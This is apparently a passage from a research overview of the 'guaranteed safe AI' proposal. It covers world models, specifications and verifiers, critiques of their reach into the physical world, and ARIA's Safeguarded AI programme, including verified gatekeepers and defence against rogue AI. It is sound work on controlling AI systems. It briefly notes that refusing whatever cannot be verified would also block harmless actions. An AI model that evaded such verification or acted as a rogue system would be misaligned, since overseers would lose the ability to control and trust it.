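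### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build the parts that general agents lack. A *guaranteed safe* system comes with a quantitative assurance, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, that rests on three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states the effects that are acceptable;
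- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the vehicle, the world model would be the equations of motion, the specification would be the rule d ≥ 0, and the barrier proof would show that the vehicle satisfies that rule. The world model need not describe everything, but it should cover all future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should *overapproximate* them by including every outcome that could happen and perhaps some that could not.

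Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. The Perseverance Mars rover team used a formal tool to check its landing software, but the tool covered only errors inside the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk according to one analysis, so such a tool does not address the other 80%. Biology is even harder to model, since a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that proofs about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

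In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on identifying specific threats and dealing with them directly.

Supporters reply that the critics set the standard too high. In a comment on Dickson's post, one reader objected that the proposals concern narrower questions than the effect of any DNA sequence on a human body. Proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens, for example, does not require simulating a body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, answers both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment there, a co-author of the proposal compares such criticism to a 1979 paper against formal methods and blames that paper for setting computer science back by decades.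 The comparison supports proofs about software better than proofs about people, because a program is already a system of symbols.

Overapproximation answers part of Dickson's objection. A robust barrier, for example, covers a whole range of braking forces without simulating the tyres. The method fails when the range of possible outcomes is too wide. For the company's agent, a sound model would have to include every way a recipient might react to an email. Since somebody could react harmfully to almost any message, the agent could send almost nothing. A narrower model would permit more emails, but someone would have to show that people never act in ways it excludes. Another reader of the reply post asked how to construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes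 guaranteed safety among its research directions but says that world models with formal guarantees remain challenging to build.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy, because some compliant cases are too complex. A system can still be safe if it refuses whatever it cannot verify, but it then also refuses some harmless actions, like a barrier layer whose safe set is smaller than necessary.

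Safeguarded AI, the largest practical test of these ideas, has since changed direction. Dalrymple founded the £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. It originally aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that the programme no longer needed to develop specialized AI for the task. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration.

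Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof and now concentrates on making society more resilient. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple has also given up on the world coordinating to make everyone use AI safely, and now sees formal tools as a way for well-behaved AI systems to prove things to one another and defend against rogue ones.

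Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann attributes the change to the critics' arguments, but it has narrowed the disagreement. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds identified much the same difficulty. Moon and Varshney's use of language models to write proofs shows that they are becoming easier to produce, but this does not make a model of human behaviour more accurate.

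The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers can specify much of a system's behaviour exactly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects with £22 million in funding. Their targets range from code on Android devices to software that contains AI agents.
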